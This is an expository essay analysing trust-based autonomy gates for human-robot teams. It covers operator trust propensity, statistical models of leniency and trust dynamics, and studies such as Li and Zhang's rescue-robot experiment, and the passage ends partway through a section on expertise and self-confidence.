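# Individual differences in trust propensity and robot autonomy that depends on operator trust

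## How a robot's autonomy can depend on its operator's trust

Most robots that work with people act partly on their own and partly under command. An operator might steer a ground robot through a doorway and then let it find its own way down the corridor. A robot's autonomy level is how much it decides or does without the operator's instruction or approval, and in some systems that level changes during a task. Designers have tied it to the operator's intentions or skill, and to the demands of the task. Some use a trust gate, a rule that lets the robot do more on its own the more the operator trusts it.

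Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, match a robot's autonomy to its operator's trust. In their search and rescue example, a responder is busy with the injured when the robot detects a gas leak that could blow up the whole site. The robot can obey the responder and keep helping a victim, or it can go and deal with the leak.

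Suppose two operators, Maria and Jonas, take turns with this robot. Each has watched it attempt 20 tasks and get 17 right, so its reliability (the share of cases in which it performs correctly) is 85% for both. On a scale from 0 to 100, Maria rates her trust at 80 and Jonas rates his at 60. If the gate lets the robot override an instruction only when trust is at least 70, the same robot with the same record leaves for the leak under Maria and stays with the victim under Jonas.

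Jonas may be wary of machines in general, or he may have spent fifteen years in rescue work and noticed a weakness that Maria missed. He may also trust the robot as much as she does but never score anything above 60. In each case, he gives the same rating and the robot gets the same autonomy. How much does a trust gate respond to the operator's disposition rather than the robot's competence, and which differences between operators should count?

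### Trust is an attitude and delegation is an act

Researchers in this field usually use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Li and Zhang instead use a popular definition from organizational psychology, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. That is closer to an intention than an attitude.

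Lee and See defined trust as an attitude because an operator's use of automation does not reliably show whether they trust it. They borrowed a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an autopilot and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. An operator with a very high workload is also likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022).

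One of these behaviours is delegation, in which the operator hands a task or decision to the system. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that measures delegation and trust separately. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with an automated partner named Otto. The game measures delegation by the share of the work they give Otto, which they can change at any moment. To measure trust, it stops the belt every 20 pieces and has players report how much they trust Otto. Delegation and trust usually rise together, but *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) cautions that the strength of the link between trust ratings and behaviour varies widely.

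Designers care about trust because operators can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. If every operator's trust were perfectly calibrated, a gate based on trust would work like a gate based on reliability, and the robot would have the same autonomy with Maria as with Jonas. Problems arise when the two trust an equally reliable robot to different degrees.

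### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, *Trust in Automation*, is the standard account of why trust varies. It covers research from January 2002 to June 2013 and includes only experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and the experimenters measured how trust, or a behaviour related to it, varied with another factor. Hoff and Bashir organized the resulting 127 studies, from 101 papers, into three layers.

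Dispositional trust, or trust propensity, is a person's tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or situation. It is supposed to stay fairly stable over time. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024) divides these into external ones, such as task difficulty and system complexity, and internal ones, such as the operator's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows of a particular system. Some of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or from experience with similar systems, and the rest develops as the operator watches the system work.

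Most of the evidence about a robot's competence affects the operator's trust through learned trust. But learned trust matches competence only loosely, because it depends on more than how often the robot succeeds. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite a finding that operators lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task than when it fails at a hard one. The same person can therefore trust two equally reliable robots to different degrees.

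Hoff and Bashir name four sources of dispositional trust: culture, age, gender and personality. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists findings for each. Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids, and extroverts were more likely to trust than people high in neuroticism. Older adults' trust in decision aids was better calibrated, though not necessarily greater, and women and men responded differently to flattery and to the automation's communication style. So a disposition can change how a person reacts to a system as well as how much trust they start with.

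None of the four is a settled cause. For automated vehicles, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes the findings on personality and culture as conflicting. It also suggests that familiarity with AI, concern about risk and confidence in one's own abilities may explain the apparent differences between age groups.

Expertise is missing from the list, and that matters for Jonas. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, place knowledge of the domain under situational trust, beside self-confidence, mood and attention. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* treats expertise and prior experience as situational and learned factors. The exact shelf is less important than the reason for moving it off the dispositional one: expertise belongs to a particular field, grows with training,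 and can include knowledge of how a machine is likely to fail. Experts in a process may start out trusting its automation less than other users do, as *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* notes. If Jonas's 60 comes from his years of rescue work, it may be information about the robot. If it comes from a general dislike of machines, it isn't. (An expert can also be wrong, of course, or have too much faith in doing things by hand.)

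The line between disposition and experience is blurry. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) treats propensity as a relatively stable trait that comes partly from a person's history with technology. A person who has had trouble with machines all his life has a low propensity to trust before he uses the rescue robot. If his trouble was with one earlier rescue robot, its effect on his trust would count as learned trust in Hoff and Bashir's scheme.

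### From a signal to an autonomy level

A trust gate collects a signal from the operator, uses it to estimate their trust, and sets the autonomy level based on that estimate.

Asking operators to rate their trust is the most direct way to measure it. In the drone experiment in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), participants moved a slider on a 100-point scale during the task to show how much they trusted the drone at that moment. Ratings interrupt the work, so designers often look for signals that the operator gives off anyway. Some are behavioural, such as whether the operator uses the automation, for how long, and when they take over. Others are physiological, such as skin conductance, eye movements or brain activity, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the meaning of these physiological signals depends heavily on the task.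 Trust is harder to measure with a disaster robot, which may be far from its operator and out of sight. Li and Zhang inferred it from the commands that passed between operator and robot and from when people sent them.

The estimate can simply be the latest rating. More often it comes from a statistical model that combines new and earlier signals, so that one odd rating or takeover doesn't sharply change the robot's behaviour. $\hat{T}$ denotes the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100.

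Designers commonly use $\hat{T}$ to set a robot's autonomy in one of two ways. The first is to pick a threshold $\tau$. The robot runs in its high-autonomy mode when $\hat{T} \geq \tau$ and in its low-autonomy mode otherwise. The gate in the gas leak example works this way, with $\tau = 70$.

The other is a continuous weighting, in which the robot's plan and the operator's command both count and trust sets the balance. In its simplest form the robot carries out

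$$u = w\,u_{\text{robot}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{operator}}, \qquad w = \hat{T}/100,$$

where $u_{\text{robot}}$ is the action that the robot has planned and $u_{\text{operator}}$ is the one that the operator has commanded. Say the operator steers straight ahead and the robot's planner calls for a turn of 30 degrees to avoid an obstacle. With Maria's rating of 80 the robot turns 24 degrees. With Jonas's 60 it turns 18.

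How a robot's autonomy is calculated from its operator's trust affects which differences between people matter. With a threshold of 70, operators with trust scores of 71 and 95 get robots with the same autonomy, while operators at 69 and 71 get robots with very different autonomy. A small difference in temperament therefore matters only if it puts two operators on opposite sides of the threshold. With a continuous weighting, every difference in trust has some effect, but small differences have only small effects.

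*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) applies continuous weighting to mobile robots that people drive remotely. It models both the operator's trust in the robot and the robot's computed trust in the operator. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, helps to estimate both from several factors. The controller then plans a short stretch ahead, acts, and plans again, and the weights in that calculation shift to give the robot more or less control. In a navigation task with twenty participants, the method reduced workload by 14.3% and raised usability by 9.9% compared with switching control between two modes.

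This is decent evidence, from a small sample, that smooth adjustment is more comfortable than abrupt switching. We can learn little from it about fairness between operators, because each participant served as their own comparison. That design is sensible for comparing two controllers, but it removes differences between people from the result. A naturally wary driver could have had less automation than a naturally trusting one throughout, and the averages would look the same.

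### Measuring propensity

To find out how much of a trust signal comes from the operator's disposition, researchers need to measure that disposition separately, which they do with short questionnaires about machines in general. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, used a common one by the psychologist Stephanie Merritt and co-workers. Respondents rate its six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Another, "For the most part I distrust machines", is negative, so researchers reverse its rating before averaging the six, and a 2 becomes a 4. If Maria answers 4 to the five positive statements and 2 to the negative one, her propensity score is 4.0.

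Rai and colleagues gave this questionnaire to 97 students who were about to judge the output of an AI system that turned plain-language questions into database queries. They measured trust in that particular system with a second questionnaire, which had 12 statements rated from 1 to 7. The students completed the propensity scale once, at the start, and the system-specific scale both before and after the task. The system got only 17 of its 30 queries right, and the students trusted it less after the task. Poor performance by one system should lower trust in that system but barely change propensity, if propensity is really a stable trait.

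### Confounds

For a trust gate, a confound is anything other than the robot's reliability that changes the trust signal. Examples include an operator's trust propensity, workload, and habit of using only part of a rating scale. A busy operator, for instance, may stop taking over without trusting the robot more. Confounds matter most when they differ between operators, because the gate then gives their robots different amounts of autonomy.

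The cleanest way to expose one is to hold the machine fixed and see what still varies. Goroza and colleagues plan to do this with Otto, who will sort 20%, 50% or 80% of his share in time, depending on the round. Within each of these levels they will fit the equation

$$T_i = \mu + \beta_1 X_{1,i} + \dots + \beta_n X_{n,i} + \epsilon_i.$$

$T_i$ is the trust that person $i$ reports, $\mu$ is the average across people, each $X$ is that person's score on a trait such as propensity, each $\beta$ is the trait's weight, and $\epsilon_i$ is the remainder. Otto's capability doesn't appear in the equation because it is the same for everyone in the comparison. The experimenters also adjust the speed of the belt until each player can sort 80% of the pieces alone, so that skilled players don't look distrustful merely because they need less help.

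Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, surveyed 97 employees of a Swiss bank about ChatGPT, and their results suggest how large the effect of propensity might be. Employees one standard deviation higher in propensity reported about a third of a standard deviation more trust in ChatGPT (standardized coefficient 0.34), with their views of its performance, process and purpose held equal. Propensity was linked even more strongly to how well employees thought ChatGPT performed (0.56). Perceived performance had no statistically significant effect of its own on trust.

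The study's statistical model fitted the data poorly, its sample came from one bank, and the employees didn't use ChatGPT for their work, so they may have had little experience to judge it by. Everyone also answered all the questions in one sitting, which can make answers look more connected than they are. But if robot operators are like these bank employees, the 0.56 suggests that their disposition would still affect a trust gate even if they were asked how well the robot performs instead of how much they trust it.

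## The case that trust gates measure the operator as well as the robot

Part of a trust score comes from the robot and part comes from the person giving it. The simplest way to write this is

$$T = b + sR + e.$$

$T$ is the operator's trust and $R$ is the robot's reliability, both on a scale from 0 to 100. $b$ is the operator's leniency, the points the operator adds or subtracts regardless of how well the robot performs. It includes both trust propensity and scoring habits, such as never giving anything more than 60. $s$ is the operator's sensitivity, the amount trust changes when reliability changes by one point. $e$ is noise from everything else, such as a passing distraction.

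Suppose that Maria and Jonas both have a sensitivity of 1 and that there is no noise. Their robot is right 85% of the time, so Maria's rating of 80 gives her a leniency of −5 and Jonas's 60 gives him −25. A gate with threshold $\tau$ opens when

$$R \geq \frac{\tau - b}{s}.$$

With the threshold at 70, Maria's robot has to be right 75% of the time before it can act on its own. Jonas's has to be right 95% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in all the worked examples below.)

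Sensitivity matters too. An operator with $b = 45$ and $s = 0.4$ would rate the same robot at 79, close to Maria's rating. But if a fault cut the robot's reliability to 65%, Maria's trust would fall to 60 and her gate would close, while the other operator's trust would fall only to 71 and the robot would carry on as before.

### How much of the variation comes from the operator

Imagine a company with many operators and many robots, which it pairs at random. Lenient operators are then no more likely than strict ones to get a good robot. If the noise is also independent of everything else, and everyone is equally sensitive, the variances add up:

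$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \sigma_b^2 + s^2\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

Say $s = 1$, and the standard deviations are 15 points for leniency, 10 for reliability and 5 for noise. The share of the variance due to leniency is

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2 + 10^2 + 5^2} = \frac{225}{350} \approx 64\%.$$

Reliability accounts for 29% of the variation in trust and noise for 7%. If autonomy is proportional to trust, the simplest rule that Li and Zhang consider, the same shares apply to autonomy, so most of the variation in what the robots may do comes from who is operating them.

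Averaging more ratings from each operator raises leniency's share of the variance towards 225/325, or 69%, because it shrinks the noise but not the leniency, which affects every rating. In a more varied fleet, where reliability had a standard deviation of 30 points, leniency's share would drop to 20%. So how much a trust gate measures the operator depends on how much the robots differ, as well as how much people do.

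The worst case for the gate is a company that gives everyone the same robot. Then $R$ doesn't vary, and the difference in trust between operators $i$ and $j$ is

$$T_i - T_j = (b_i - b_j) + (s_i - s_j)R + (e_i - e_j).$$

Each term is a difference between the two people or between the moments when they gave their ratings. None of the difference in autonomy reflects competence, which is the same in both cases. With the same standard deviations as before, leniency accounts for 90% of the variance and noise for the remaining 10%.

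The gate can still be useful. If the shared robot gets worse, everyone's trust should fall, and some gates will close as they ought to. The objection is about comparisons between operators and where each operator's gate opens and closes.

Each operator's $b$ persists from day to day, as Jonas's −25 does, so it shouldn't be treated as more noise. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on ground robots that people drive remotely over rough terrain, makes a similar point about judgments of risk. One operator may accept an action that another rejects, depending on their experience, habits and tolerance for risk. Delayed feedback and an indirect view of the terrain amplify these differences.

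### Does leniency wear off?

Jonas might become less strict as he gets to know the robot. Whether he should depends on which model of trust is right, and the published models conflict.

*Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2017) models trust in a sensor that detects obstacles. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues' description of the model, trust moves at each step towards the latest experience ($E$), a running average of past trust ($C$), and a constant "expectation bias" ($B$).

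$$T_{n+1} - T_n = \alpha_e(E - T_n) + \alpha_c(C_n - T_n) + \alpha_b(B - T_n)$$

The $\alpha$ terms set how strongly each one pulls. Once trust settles, it stops changing and the running average equals it, so the left side and the middle term are both zero. If experience simply matches the robot's reliability, what remains is

$$T = \frac{\alpha_b}{\alpha_e + \alpha_b}\,B + \frac{\alpha_e}{\alpha_e + \alpha_b}\,R,$$

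which has the form $b + sR$. Take $\alpha_e = 0.3$ and $\alpha_b = 0.1$, a robot that is right 80% of the time, and two operators with biases of 80 and 20. Their trust settles at 80 and 65, and the gap of 15 points never closes, however long they work with the robot. (Akash and colleagues hold the bias constant only within one interaction. It can change before the next.)

An older model by Lee and Moray has no such constant. They fitted it to data from people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days. In the model, two people with the same coefficients who watch the same performance end up with the same trust, wherever they started. If trust keeps 90% of its value from one trial to the next, a gap of 20 points shrinks to about 2 points after 20 trials. In a model by Xu and Dudek, trust gains or loses a fixed bias at every step, so the gap in trust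 between two operators with different biases keeps growing.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, let both the constant and the sensitivity differ from person to person, and let each person respond differently to good and bad performance. Their 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for survivors and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. About a third lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, a pattern the researchers call pessimistic. About 8% showed the reverse.

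The study is decent evidence that people's trust changes differently during the same task, but weaker evidence of how closely trust follows the robots' competence. Participants chose how widely the robots spread out, so they partly determined the search results themselves. In the pessimistic group, the fitted effect of performance on trust was also negative, as if trust fell when the search went well. This looks more like a measurement problem than a real effect.

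### Two operators with imagined track records

A model can also represent a person's starting attitude as an imagined track record for the robot. Operator A begins as if she had seen 8 successes and 2 failures, and Operator B as if he had seen 2 successes and 8 failures. Each adds the robot's actual successes and failures to the imagined record, and trust is the share of successes in the total. Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a model of this kind, treating trust as a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the success and failure counts.

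If the robot succeeds in a share $r$ of its trials, then after $n$ trials trust will on average be close to

$$T = \frac{a + rn}{10 + n},$$

where $a$ is 8 for A and 2 for B. Trust now runs from 0 to 1, and the gate opens at 0.7.

If B gets a good robot that succeeds 80% of the time, his gate opens when $2 + 0.8n \geq 0.7(10 + n)$, which takes 50 trials. If A gets a worse robot that succeeds 60% of the time, her gate is open from the start and stays open as long as $8 + 0.6n \geq 0.7(10 + n)$, which holds for 10 trials.

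| Trials watched | A, 80% robot | B, 80% robot | A, 60% robot | B, 60% robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

A trusts the bad robot more than B trusts the good one until the thirtieth trial. During the first ten trials, the trust gate lets only the bad robot act on its own.

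Both operators learn sensibly. They differ only in their initial beliefs, and with enough evidence their beliefs converge. If they learn more slowly, the mismatch lasts longer. For example, if they give each trial half the weight it deserves, which is close to what some experiments have found, B needs 100 trials to open his gate, and A's gate stays open for 20.

Whether 50 trials is a lot depends on the robot's job. A warehouse robot might complete them in a morning, while a rescue robot might encounter only two gas leaks in a year.

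Some differences between operators never fade, even in a model based on counts. Guo and Yang assume that a failure moves trust more than a success does. If B counts every failure twice, his trust in the 80% robot approaches $0.8/(0.8 + 0.4)$, or 0.67, and his gate never opens. If A also counted failures twice, her gate would close after about 25 trials. With this robot and this threshold, the weight a person puts on failure eventually matters more than the attitude they started with.

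### The gate can withhold the evidence

B needs to watch the robot work alone in 50 trials, but he may never get to, because the gate doesn't let it work alone until he trusts it. If the low-autonomy mode leaves one task in ten to the robot, he needs 500 tasks to see 50 trials. If it leaves none, his trust stays at 0.2 permanently. A sees a trial with every task, so she soon finds out what is wrong with her bad robot. The gate therefore tends to let operators correct overtrust but not undertrust.

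Psychologists and economists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that it occurs whenever a bad impression leads to fewer further trials than a good one, even if people don't avoid the option altogether.

In Denrell's example, a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner then draws ten more if the average of the first two is positive, but only one more if it is negative. On average, ten more draws bring a first average of +1 down to 1/6, while one more draw brings a first average of −1 up only to −2/3. Over all learners, the final estimate averages −0.14 instead of 0, and 59% of learners finish with an estimate below 0.

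A learner who weighs the evidence by Bayes' rule can still underestimate the robot. Denrell proved that such learners' beliefs are right on average, but that when higher beliefs lead to more trials, most learners end up with beliefs that are too low (he assumed normal distributions). His learners choose how much to sample. With a trust gate, the robot's rule determines this instead, so B's trust can stay too low however open-minded B is.

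The gate can even create differences between operators who started out the same. Suppose a group of operators all start with 7 imagined successes and 3 imagined failures, exactly at the threshold of 0.7, and the robot succeeds 80% of the time. For one operator in five, the robot fails on the first trial, which lowers their trust to 7/11, or 0.64, and closes the gate. A first failure on the second or third trial also closes it, so the gate closes for 49% of the group within three trials. If the robot gets no more trials alone after that, their trust stays where it fell. Later failures close the gate for some of the rest, and only about four operators in ten learn that the robot works well. Someone reading the logs later could easily mistake the others for people who were distrustful from the start.

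How serious this problem is depends on what the operator can see while the gate is closed. If a robot reports gas leaks, B can check its reports against what he finds, even when the robot isn't allowed to act on them. A designer could also display what the robot would have done. Either would give B some of his missing trials, but wouldn't show him how well the robot carries out a task it has only planned.

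### Confounders and irrelevant variance

People often call leniency a confound. That word covers two different problems, and fixing one can leave the other untouched.

In causal inference, a confounder is defined relative to the effect of one thing (the exposure) on another (the outcome). Statisticians traditionally counted any variable that precedes the exposure and is associated with both. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this is too broad, because adjusting for some of these variables adds bias. They propose, roughly, that a confounder belongs to some minimal set of variables that is enough to remove the bias. Adjusting for such a variable typically blocks a "backdoor path", a route that connects the exposure to the outcome through something that influences the exposure.

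For example, a site might send operators to a refresher course if they have old, unreliable robots or are nervous about machines. Even if the course changes nobody's trust, attendance will go along with both low reliability and low trust. The attendees who have reliable robots are mostly there because they are nervous, so comparing only attendees makes reliable robots seem to lower trust.

Whether leniency confounds the effect of reliability on trust depends on how the company pairs operators with robots. If it pairs them at random, leniency affects trust but is unrelated to which robot a person gets, so it makes estimates of the effect less precise without biasing them. If managers give the most reliable robots to the keenest operators, leniency is a confounder, and a naive comparison would attribute to reliability some of the trust that comes from the operators' enthusiasm.

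A trust gate can confound estimates of whether autonomy improves a team's results. Lenient operators' robots get more autonomy, and leniency may also affect results in other ways, for instance because lenient operators check less. Suppose wary operators succeed at 90% of their tasks and lenient ones at 80%, whatever the autonomy level. The gate opens for 20% of the wary operators' tasks and 80% of the lenient operators' tasks, and both groups do the same number of tasks. High-autonomy tasks then succeed 82% of the time and low-autonomy tasks 88%. The company might conclude that autonomy does harm, although it has no effect in this example. Comparing tasks within each group would avoid this mistake.

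A gate that uses trust to gauge a robot's competence has a measurement problem, whether or not anyone is estimating a causal effect. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) calls this problem construct-irrelevant variance, meaning lasting variation in a score that comes from something other than what the score is supposed to measure. Messick gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers get low marks for reasons unrelated to the subject. In the same way, a robot scores lower with a distrustful operator and higher with a very lenient one, for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

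In the company that pairs people and robots at random, leniency doesn't confound the effect of reliability on trust, but it still makes up 64% of the variance in the scores.

Messick adds, however, that if the only aim of the knowledge test is to predict performance in a job that also requires reading, then reading skill belongs in the score. Likewise, if a gate is meant to predict whether Jonas will put up with being overruled, it should measure his wariness. The objection applies to gates whose designers treat trust as a stand-in for competence. Even in those gates, any part of Jonas's strictness that comes from his rescue experience may belong in the score.

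### Unequal autonomy between groups

If leniency varies with age or culture, a trust gate will give robots more autonomy with some groups of operators than with others, even if the system has no data on either trait.

Suppose two groups use the same robot, and trust averages 75 in the first and 67.5 in the second only because the first group is more lenient. If leniency and noise vary within each group as before, trust has a standard deviation of about 16 in each. If trust is also normally distributed, a gate at 70 opens for 62% of the first group and 44% of the second. A gate at 90 opens for 17% and 8%. The groups' average leniency differs by only half a standard deviation, but with the stricter gate the first group is more than twice as likely to get the high-autonomy mode. With a continuous weighting, the average gap would be 7.5 percentage points.

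Wary operators lose out when the robot is good, because they do more work by hand and may look less productive than they are. When the robot is bad, lenient operators get more of its mistakes.

*Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* (2019), for example, found that participants in the US trusted the system less than participants in India did and reacted more strongly when it missed something. Such differences are hard to interpret, because people from different cultures may trust machines to different degrees, or they may trust them equally and use rating scales differently. Questionnaires on people's propensity to trust one another have had this problem, according to Purdue's Daniels School in *Measuring Trust Across Cultures* (2026), and David Schoorman and his co-authors have proposed one that is meant to work the same way in every culture.

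The gate produces the same inequality either way, but the remedy differs. Messick treats harm from a faulty measure as a measurement problem and harm from correctly measuring a real difference as a matter of social policy. If one group merely avoids the top of the scale, its scores are wrong and should be corrected. If the group really does trust robots less, its scores are accurate, and someone has to decide whether its members' attitudes should determine how much help they get from a robot.

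### What the objection needs

The examples show how a trust gate could respond mostly to its operators. Whether real gates do so depends on facts about people that can't be worked out by arithmetic.

The differences between operators have to be large compared with the differences between their robots. If the gate uses a threshold, they also have to be large enough to put operators on different sides of it. The differences have to last, too. If B's caution wears off in 50 trials and his job involves thousands, it hardly matters, unless the gate keeps him from watching the robot.

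For this case to hold, differences in trust propensity also have to affect how readily operators delegate. This is clearest for a gate that infers trust from behaviour, such as how often an operator takes over, because disposition can affect the estimate only by changing what the operator does. In a gate based on ratings, an operator's leniency affects the estimate directly. If wary operators delegate just as readily as trusting ones, whatever they say in a questionnaire, a ratings-based gate would hold back robots that their operators would gladly have let work. That would strengthen the case against ratings and weaken the case against behavioural signals.

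The evidence on delegation is mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI assistance. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined 132 samples on people's trust in leaders and coworkers. Propensity helped explain how much risk people took and how well they did their jobs, even with trust held constant. If the same held for robots, propensity would affect a behavioural gate both through trust and directly. But the studies of AI assistance are closer to the case of a robot than studies of trust between people.

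## The case for letting differences between operators shape autonomy

Designers can tie autonomy to trust without treating trust as a stand-in for competence. Li and Zhang want a robot that its operator will accept. They think a wary operator can undo the benefits of a capable robot, whatever caused the wariness, so the robot's behaviour should take that wariness into account. Other researchers start from the operator's skill, because a beginner and an expert need different amounts of help from the same machine.

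### When the operator overrides the robot back

Li and Zhang argue that people with little trust in a robot may stop using it or micromanage it, which hurts performance and adds to everyone's work. *Tele-Traversability* also lists excessive monitoring among the effects of distrust. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that operators of a simulated pasteurization plant checked automation more often if they didn't trust it.

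A small calculation shows when a robot should give way. Say the robot and its operator disagree, and the robot's plan would succeed 85% of the time and the operator's 75%. The robot should apparently go ahead. But if the operator cancels the robot's action halfway through, the lost time cuts the chance of success to 55%. With $c$ as the chance that the operator cancels, going ahead succeeds with probability

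$$0.85(1-c) + 0.55c = 0.85 - 0.30c,$$

which beats 0.75 only if $c$ is below one third. With an operator who cancels one action in five, the robot should go ahead, for a success rate of 79%. With one who cancels three in five it should obey, because going ahead would succeed only 67% of the time.

Why the operator cancels doesn't matter here, unless the operator tends to object when the robot is wrong. This is therefore a real argument for letting an operator's disposition affect the robot's autonomy. But trust is useful only if it predicts $c$, the quantity that matters.

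### Li and Zhang's gate

Li and Zhang define a robot's autonomy level as $L_\alpha = 1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the robot follows an instruction that contradicts its own reasoning. A robot with an autonomy level of 0.9 follows one such instruction in ten on average. Their simplest rule makes autonomy proportional to the estimated trust level $L_\beta$, so $L_\alpha \propto L_\beta$.

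If the two are equal, Maria's trust of 80 gives her a robot that obeys 20% of conflicting instructions, and Jonas's 60 gives him one that obeys 40%. The gap grows if they repeat an order. Suppose each orders the robot back to the victim three times, and it decides afresh each time. Maria's robot has a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of putting the gas leak first all three times, and Jonas's has a 22% chance ($0.6^3$). Repeating orders therefore reduces the robot's autonomy below its setting, and wary operators probably repeat orders more often.

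The robots estimate trust from messages, using a method called relational event modelling. It gives every possible message a rate, which is high for common messages and low for rare ones:

$$\lambda = \lambda_0 \exp\left(\sum_p \theta_p S_p\right).$$

Each $S_p$ is a feature of the situation, and each $\theta_p$ is its weight. Li and Zhang's features include how often the sender has sent that kind of message before, whether the sender is human, and how much the sender trusts the receiver. If trust has a weight of −2 for status questions such as "What are you doing?", a rise in trust from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies the rate of these questions by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. A burst of them is therefore evidence of low trust.

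Li and Zhang estimate the weights from a practice period and the operator's own trust ratings. They then hold the weights fixed and use Bayes' rule to update the trust estimate as new messages arrive.

They don't think matching autonomy to trust is enough, because a robot whose operator starts out wary would be stuck with little autonomy. So at the start of a partnership, or after something damages trust, their robots also try to build trust. A robot might explain why it plans to disobey and ask for confirmation, or give its estimate of the chance of an explosion. Once trust is stable, the robot goes back to matching its autonomy to the operator's trust.

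### A baseline that deferred to each person's trust

To test this, Li and Zhang had 16 college students play a simulated earthquake rescue game, each with two robots. Only the robots could sense the gas leak, put out fires or carry the injured, and only the student could treat the injured. The students practised with one robot at an autonomy level of 0.9 and another at 0.1, then rated their trust in each on a 10-point scale.

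Every student then played with two versions of the system. In the baseline, each robot's autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the student's rating. In the other, the robots kept updating their estimates of trust, adjusted their autonomy, and tried to repair trust when it was low. This version avoided an explosion in almost every trial, significantly more often than the baseline. Students also sent fewer commands, and all 16 preferred it. Successful trials took about as long with either version.

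The result supports the idea that acceptance matters, since the robots that tried to raise their operators' trust when it was low did better and were more popular. But it also counts against letting trust alone set autonomy, because the baseline was a trust gate that deferred to each student's stated attitude throughout, and it did worse. Li and Zhang observed that students tended to start with little trust, which in the baseline would have kept the robots obedient even when only the robots could sense the gas.

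The better version both adjusted the robots' autonomy and added explanations, so the study can't show which change helped. The explanations may have helped by telling students about a danger they couldn't detect, in which case a robot with fixed autonomy might have done as well if it had given them too. Separating the two effects would take four versions, with fixed or adjustable autonomy, each with and without trust repair. A fifth, in which the robots overrode everyone freely, would show whether autonomy needed to depend on trust at all.

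### A robot that gives way only to stubborn people

An earlier experiment did include a robot that always overrode its user. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table by steering a robot arm with a joystick. Each person chose which bottle to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice.

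One group's robot always went for the better bottle, and another group's followed the user. The third group's robot estimated how willing its user was to adapt. It moved towards the better bottle at first, then switched to the user's choice if the user didn't adapt. Its designers gave it 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, minus 0.32 for each step on which it and the user seemed to be aiming for different bottles. About three steps of conflict therefore cancel the one-point gain. Without the penalty, the robot would always go for the better bottle, whatever its user did.

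The robot that always overrode people scored best, but people trusted it least. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people steered to the better bottle in their last trial. With the robot that always followed its user, 15 of 17 kept their original choice throughout. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that always overrode them, and not significantly less than the one that always followed them.

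This is better evidence than Li and Zhang's that adapting to the person can preserve trust while reducing performance. It doesn't show that the trust is worth the lost performance. Nikolaidis and colleagues justify having the robot give way as a way to prevent disuse, but each person did the task only three times and had no way to do it without the robot. The designers also chose the penalty that made the robot give way.

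One clear advantage of their robot over a gate based on ratings is that it responds to what the user does. A person who is suspicious of robots but follows a good suggestion still gets the better bottle.

### The same robot for an expert and a beginner

Lee and Moray found that operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, and to work by hand when their self-confidence is higher. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same pattern in a warehouse management task. Operators may even use unreliable automation if the alternative is worse. According to *Understanding Is Key*, people running a simulated pasteurization plant did so during faults they couldn't manage by hand.

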